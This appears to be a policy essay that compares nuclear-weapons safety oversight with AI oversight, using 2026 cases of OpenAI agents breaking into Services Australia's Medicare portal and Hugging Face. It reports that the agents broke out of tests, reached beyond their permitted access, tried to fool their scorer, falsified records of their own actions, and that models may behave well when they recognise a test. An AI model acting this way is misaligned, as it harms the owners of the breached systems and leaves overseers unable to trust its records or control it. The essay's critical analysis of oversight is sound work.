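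The table may also make the industry look quicker to disclose break-ins than it is, because it includes only those that somebody has disclosed. Suppose that companies have ten break-ins in a year, disclose five within three months and hide the other five for ten years. At the end of the year, an observer would see only five break-ins, all disclosed promptly. The hydrogen bomb that the *Ticonderoga* lost in 1965 would have been missing from a table like this for more than fifteen years. There is already some evidence of a longer list. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

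### Eighty-three days in Australia

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the safeguards usual in the company's public models. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal holds totals rather than patients' files, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal records.

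The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the affair in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The delay therefore divides into two parts:

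83 days = 54 days before the record + 29 days after it

OpenAI may have known before it wrote the record, so late discovery accounts for at most 54 days of the delay, and late notice accounts for at least 29 days, about a third of the total.

OpenAI attributed the second part to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. He conceded that this "was not good enough" and that it is better to give notice with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

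Some checking was reasonable, since a search through billions of runs will turn up false alarms. But while OpenAI checked, anyone else who found the portal's weakness could have exploited it. Services Australia confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. An earlier warning, even an incomplete one, would have let it do so in August.

The strongest evidence against concealment is that OpenAI sent the email. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without it. In the reporting-cost model, the chance of discovery was low and OpenAI would have risked little by staying silent.

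OpenAI chose a poor way to deliver the news. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable.

The Australian government then took two weeks to tell the public, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for that part of the delay. The news took nine days to reach Albanese's office. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing be published without "mutual agreement". The next day a minister's aide suggested bringing in the country's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had a good reason to wait, because it was still checking its logs, but the messages also show that officials were worried about how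 the timing would look.

That same week, OpenAI had published a timetable for such disclosures and described six incidents in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). It promised to publish an incident within six business days once the case was "ready for disclosure", or within twelve if it needed a minor investigation. The Medicare break-in was not among the six. The timetable lets OpenAI judge when a case is ready, so the company largely controls when the six or twelve days begin. Military units had similar discretion when they graded their own accidents.

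The first public account also understated the extent of the agents' access. In September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

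### What OpenAI's staff had seen before Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe.

OpenAI gave notice of the attack quickly once it understood what had happened. After an alert on its network on 19 July, its investigators connected the attack on 20 July to agents that the company was testing for their hacking ability. They told Hugging Face the same day, and OpenAI went public on 21 July.

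OpenAI took a long time to understand the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledges that an internal team had seen signs of the problem in late May, when agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, a second alarm led responders to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

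OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. If so, people in the company had the information in May and June, but it did not reach those who decided to restart the tests. Similarly, many nuclear accident reports did not reach Sandia's designers. OpenAI admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

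Some of the ignorance was also avoidable. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full ability, and the models ran without the automatic review it uses in its products. When OpenAI later applied that review to a set of the agents' records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. There is a sound reason not to block an agent during a test of its ability, but OpenAI could have used a monitor that only alerted staff without spoiling the measurement.

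On this evidence, the problem in the Hugging Face case was mainly late discovery, though this relies on OpenAI's own account of what its leaders knew.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The three took no payment. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI agents and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but twice invited them back when they found gaps in the data.

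OpenAI described looking up answers online as a primary driver of the attack, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

The review was less useful for establishing who had known what. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July. The reviewers give 26 June as the official starting date, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later. The review excluded the May sightings and OpenAI's own investigation, so it cannot confirm or refute the company's explanation for missing the warnings.

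OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published review. The reviewers said they had noted every cut that was important to their conclusions. They noted one, about how the main model was trained and used. Readers of censored Pentagon documents rarely get this much help in judging what is missing.

The records had a weakness with no parallel in the nuclear cases. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had deliberately falsified the record of its own actions. All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler falsifications. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

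### Bad results that companies published or acted on

Most of the damaging dates in the Hugging Face case come from OpenAI's own 37-page report, published about five weeks after the first announcement. The Air Force was reportedly much less forthcoming when Congress asked about the Minuteman codes. But OpenAI was under outside pressure to be open by then, since Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena earlier that week, according to Axios, and Hugging Face had its own evidence.

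AI companies also publish system cards, which describe how a new model performed in tests, including tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Nuclear weapons never came with such a public document. But developers choose what to include in a system card, and they cannot report a break-in that nobody has noticed.

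In September OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that a bad test result reached people who could act on it, and that they accepted a commercial cost. SAC, by comparison, kept the SRAM-A on its alert bombers for years after Sandia's warnings. The decision is weaker evidence of openness, since the public learned of it from a newspaper.

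### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had kept a security failure from the public before. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee forum (Metz, 2024, *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, *New York Times*). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

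The executives deliberately stayed silent, but they probably did not conceal the hack from anyone entitled to know, since the board had the facts and no customer had lost anything. However, they relied on their own guess about who the hacker was, which the FBI was better placed to check.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to keep out foreign spies. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident and had then received a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking information. He disputed that what he had shared was a leak, and said the company had told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again.

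OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. It also said that it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told the board about it before he joined, so he may have been describing a different incident. No released document shows conclusively why OpenAI dismissed him.

More current and former insiders have since described similar warnings. In November 2026, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had warned executives and the board for years about overly broad access to internal documents and poorly checked software. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays the report in Romanian. According to UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці*, the warnings began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and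 some employees felt that managers cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools. The sources are anonymous, and their warnings were mostly about spies and leaks, not about agents escaping from tests. If their account is right, the warnings reached the company's leaders, who gave them less weight than the staff wanted. The same thing happened to Sandia's engineers with their retrofits.

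### California's accusation

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from tests while it assured the public that the tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI responded that it had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major AI laboratory has identified.

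Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the figure comes from OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that hid its incidents would have given the state a smaller number to quote.

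A company can tell a regulator or a victim about a failure without telling the public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to Inc. Russia, California says that most such cases had not previously been public. The organisations needed to know so that they could repair their systems. The public's right to know depends partly on reporting laws, which were still being developed in 2026.

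"Ignored" and "missed" are also very different accusations. If the people who vouched for the controls had heard about the sightings in May or the alarm in June, the state would have a case of concealment like the one Blair made against SAC. Otherwise, their assurances were wrong but not dishonest. OpenAI's published timeline is consistent with both possibilities, and no court has ruled.

Internal messages could show which it was, and several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Historians of nuclear weapons waited decades for similar records, and many are still secret.

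## Oversight arrangements for AI that draw on the nuclear record

Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, when he wrote *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* in 2013. He set out a hopeful argument, whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman. The argument is that political and business leaders will probably see human-level AI coming, that they will then probably take safety measures, and that the measures will work. Muehlhauser was not much comforted, because he put the chance of no visible signals above 10 per cent and thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning.

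He asked readers for historical comparisons and suggested nuclear weapons as one. That June, in *Elites and AI*, he said his own answer was "probably not". He later posted passages from Schlosser's *Command and Control* and many other books, but said he was collecting material, not analysing it. The nuclear record bears most directly on whether leaders act once warned. The Fowler Letter warned Washington in 1974, but SAC kept the SRAM-A missile on alert until 1990.

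AI safety researchers also cite Bruce Blair's story of the eight zeros as an example of how people can make a lock useless. They repeat a short version that leaves out the doubts about what the zeros did and who chose them.

*Case study* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the campaign by Bob Peurifoy and his colleagues at Sandia. It credits their persistence and their allies, such as Senator Glenn, whom no agency could easily punish. Its author spent only a few weeks on the research and claimed fairly low confidence. The essay also acknowledges that the end of the Cold War may have done more to change minds than the engineers did.

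Most of the wider literature covers other parts of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups: the early control of the technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. None of these groups is about military commands that hid weaknesses in their own weapons. The works on domestic regulation come closest, but they draw mainly on civilian nuclear power, where a regulator can refuse a licence.

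Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, changes quickly and comes largely from private companies. They add that people disagree about AI's risks far more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, for example by showing what will not work. That is a fair defence of cautionary lessons, but anyone who proposes copying a nuclear safeguard still has to show that it would work in an AI company.

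### Inspectors with their own experts

The JCAE could inspect bases in Europe in 1960 because it had legal authority over nuclear matters, and weapon scientists advised it. The government institutes that test AI in Britain and the United States have experts but lack such authority, and they examine models under voluntary agreements with developers. These are the UK AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

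Neither institute has a statutory right to demand an unreleased model, search a company's records or watch its internal tests. They need the company's permission, much as the State Department needed General Norstad's to see the European bases. An institute that will need access again next year also has a reason to soften its criticism, as Sandia's president did in 1989 when he toned down a warning to stay on good terms with the office he reported to.

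The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

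In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company could see models that no customer can use and hear about problems before anyone writes a formal report.

The AEC's custodians were also outsiders at the sites where they worked, and their authority depended on the cooperation of several hundred soldiers. Embedded evaluators will be in a similar position if the company chooses them, decides what they may read and can remove them. A government that wanted to keep them in place could give them a legal right to stay and a regulator to report to.

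Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The auditor could still be useful, but a company that breaks the accord risks only its reputation.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who would audit AI. SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify AI models. Its early version gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither had become law by the end of that year. Under SB 813, developers might have favoured the most lenient certifier. Hatz describes a proposal that would reduce this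 danger by having private auditors check governance and security while a public body tests the models for the most serious risks.

### The power to withhold approval

Peurifoy could keep a new weapon out of the stockpile by refusing to sign its release. The nearest counterpart at OpenAI is a board committee that can delay a model's release over safety concerns. This gives the power to directors, who depend on staff to tell them what is wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that technical staff as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. The proposal is for a single central project, which would not lose customers to a competitor by pausing.

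California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not give the state power to block the release of an AI model. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

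New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, would shift the burden of proof to AI developers. Regulators would set limits on particular risks, and a developer could proceed only after showing that its risks were below those limits. The proposal draws on nuclear regulation, which requires a reactor's designer to show that serious core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years.

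One of their example limits is a chance of 1 in 100,000 that AI leads to a biological weapon with global consequences. They offer it only as an illustration, but it has the flaw that William Stevens found in the old weapon requirements, because it does not specify whether the chance is per model, per developer or per year. Suppose regulators approve 50 models a year for 20 years. If the limit applies to each model, the total risk could reach

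50 × 20 × 1/100,000 = 1/100

If it applies to the whole industry each year, the total is at most 1 in 5,000. (The number of models is invented.)

A developer would also struggle to prove that it had met either limit. Wasil and colleagues suggest using evidence of how a model behaves, what goes on inside it and how the developer trained it. They acknowledge that attempts to read a model's internal workings had not yet produced findings that would strengthen such a case. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) quote the UK institute's warning that evaluations cannot act as a "certification" that a system is safe. They still want an international network of such institutes to have the authority to pause development when the risk is unacceptable.

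These positions are compatible, because a failed test can be reason enough to stop even if a passed test doesn't prove safety. Stan Spray's burned circuit boards showed that older weapons might detonate in a fire, though no such test could have shown that a weapon never would.

The timing of a veto is a bigger problem. Peurifoy could block new weapons by withholding his signature, but he had no such power over the thousands already in service. A veto over public release has the opposite gap because it doesn't cover what a company does with a model before release. Preventing the attack on Hugging Face would have required the power to stop an internal test.

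### A protected route to the top

Peurifoy's warning reached the Secretary of Energy only because a senator happened to visit Sandia. Sidney Drell told Congress the next year that people in the laboratories had raised the alarm but had no effective way to get their warnings to the top. Gordon Moe later said that nobody had brought him the problem while he was at the White House in the early 1970s, and that he thought he would have passed it on if they had.

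SB 53 requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, but an officer accused in a report does not receive it. Employees can also go to California's attorney general or to federal authorities, and the developer may not punish them for doing so.

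If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. A rule like this might have helped settle the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, before the law existed. Peurifoy had much less protection. According to a note in his papers, he received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Senator Glenn.

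The strongest protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary software engineer who notices something strange in a log may fall outside that group, and so may a contractor. The danger must also be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. (Employees can report a breach of the law itself without meeting that test.)

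Such a high threshold discourages early warnings. The OpenAI team that saw separate agents exchanging messages in late May 2026 had found a fault in a test, but could hardly have shown that fifty lives were at stake. Other California laws protect workers who report suspected lawbreaking, but many problems in AI tests break no law. A company could fix this itself by opening its anonymous channel to everyone and accepting reports of any unexplained behaviour.

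The person at the end of a protected channel may still do nothing. The Sandia engineers could reach General Graves at the AEC, but he did not respond. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes mandatory reports in addition to protected channels. Leaders would receive these reports at regular intervals, whenever training passed set amounts of computing, and whenever staff detected worrying abilities. They would therefore hear some bad news even if no employee was brave enough to volunteer it.

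### Reporting near misses without punishment

Four reports of bombs running through their firing sequence during unloading were useful to a weapon designer because they described near misses, in which nothing had exploded. Current AI laws mostly require reports after incidents more serious than a near miss.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |
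| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's reporting deadlines come from a voluntary code. The AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It has separate reporting rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but the EU decided in 2026 to postpone most duties for these uses until December 2027 or later.

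California counts the theft of a model or a loss of control over one as a critical safety incident only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

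The Pentagon's definition of a Broken Arrow also depended mostly on the outcome. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so it would probably not have been reportable in California unless the deception clause applied. If the 15-day deadline had run from 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of the break-in, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Even a report filed on time would have gone to California's emergency office, not to the agency whose website was vulnerable.

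None of these rules provides leniency for a company that reports a near miss. American aviation rules have provided it since the 1970s. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not enforce flight rules, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The work Hatz reviews also draws on aviation and nuclear power for models of incident reporting, and it includes a suggestion that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would leave developers less of the discretion that let military units grade their own mishaps.

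Leniency is harder to justify when an AI company has harmed a third party. But a lack of leniency can discourage careful counting of incidents. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own count of its incidents, which may lead other companies to count theirs less carefully. A regulator could agree not to use near-miss reports as evidence of fault while leaving victims free to sue over actual damage. It would also need to punish companies for hiding incidents, because otherwise a company could report only the trivial ones.

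### Testing without notice

When SAC's inspectors arrived with less than an hour's warning, they saw a bomber wing much as it was on an ordinary day. Researchers can test a released AI model in a similar way by opening an account, asking whatever they like and publishing what they find. The company may never know which customers were running tests, but its terms of use may forbid some tests, and it can close accounts.

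Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without notice, because the company has to grant access and so knows when the test will happen and which version the tester will see. Units at nuclear bases put forward their best people for announced inspections, and an AI company can similarly submit a version of its model prepared for the test. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking and released a different version to the public. Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, but many people took the high score to be the released model's.

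The model can also spoil the test. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI systems could sometimes recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will see it misbehave only 1 per cent of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

(These figures are invented.) The test also has to look like ordinary work to the model, and keeping the test date from the company does not ensure that. Testers can do this most easily by using tasks from real work or by examining records of what the model did when nobody was testing it.

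Those records are inside the company. An embedded evaluator with the right to inspect any day's logs without warning would come closer to SAC's old inspections than any current arrangement does. The evaluator would also need a way to detect altered records, since some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their records.

California's SB 53 gives regulators a limited view of how large AI developers use their own models internally. The developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. Because the company writes the assessment, it is closer to a military unit's report on its own readiness than to an inspection.

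### Where the two settings differ

Sandia designed most of a bomb's safety parts, SAC operated the bomb, and a separate group of reviewers judged whether it was safe. A single AI company designs a model, uses it in its own research and runs most of the tests before release. Peurifoy could go around SAC because he worked for Sandia, but an engineer at an AI company who distrusts a test result usually works for the same chief executive as the people who want to release the model.

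Having one employer also has advantages. Sandia spent fifteen years asking other organisations to change weapons it did not control. An AI company's leaders, if convinced, can stop a test or withdraw a model within hours, without another department's consent or budget. Bad news also passes through fewer levels of management to reach them, though OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that it can still fail to arrive.

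The competitive pressures differ too. SAC feared a Soviet attack and kept doubtful weapons on alert to be ready for one. An AI company fears that a rival will release a better model first, and it has investors and customers to satisfy. If a pause applies to only one company, that company loses business, which is a reason to prefer rules that bind all of them. But unlike SAC, an AI company can also lose customers if they distrust it.

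Outsiders know more about AI than they ever did about nuclear weapons. Anyone can question a released model millions of times, but nobody outside the weapons programme could test how a Mark 28 bomb behaved in a fire. AI employees are also freer to speak publicly. If the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy had resigned to campaign in public, he would have lost his security clearance and his access to the evidence. An AI researcher can resign and publish their concerns the same week, within the limits of confidentiality agreements.

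Nuclear weapon components are easier to test than AI models, however. Engineers could burn a switch in a furnace to find the temperature at which it failed, and the next switch of that design would behave in much the same way. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a question can considerably change an AI model's test result. Testers also cannot anticipate every situation in which the model might do harm. An inspector with the same powers would therefore learn less from a day in an AI laboratory than from a day in a nuclear weapons laboratory.

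### Whether a company can install a safety culture

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to this whole approach. Drawing on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, they argue that safety depends on an entire system of people, incentives and technology, so no isolated practice can supply it. Organisations with a "no bad news" culture adopt safety practices without changing how they work. The paper warns of symbolic compliance, standards that are easy to game, and audits that become rituals with no proven link to fewer accidents.

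Much of the nuclear record supports the view that safeguards can become formalities. Examples include Minuteman's enabling step, the shared test answers at Malmstrom and the skipped checks at Minot. An AI company could just as easily keep an embedded evaluator or an anonymous hotline for show.

Some safeguards work regardless of the culture around them. A weak link disables a warhead by failing early in a fire, whether or not the local commander cares about safety. Cheney's order took the SRAM-A off the bombers without first changing anyone's mind about the danger of charred circuit boards. Air Force inspectors found more faults after 2007 because they looked harder, even though officers' fear of mistakes persisted for years.

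Kroll and colleagues still recommend particular measures: senior posts for safety staff, honest reviews after near misses, and incentives that make room for habitual critics, whom they call "curmudgeons". Sandia had something similar in Stan Spray's group, which reported to upper management rather than to weapon project managers. Spray had no authority over the designers, so he had to persuade them with damaged parts. He thought they listened because his group was independent.

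This suggests that an AI company can begin with safeguards that don't depend on goodwill, such as a monitor that cuts off an agent's network access when the agent leaves its permitted area, or a regulator's right to copy the logs. Reporting channels and independent critics can follow, since they need more trust, and employees will judge them by what happens to the first person who uses them.
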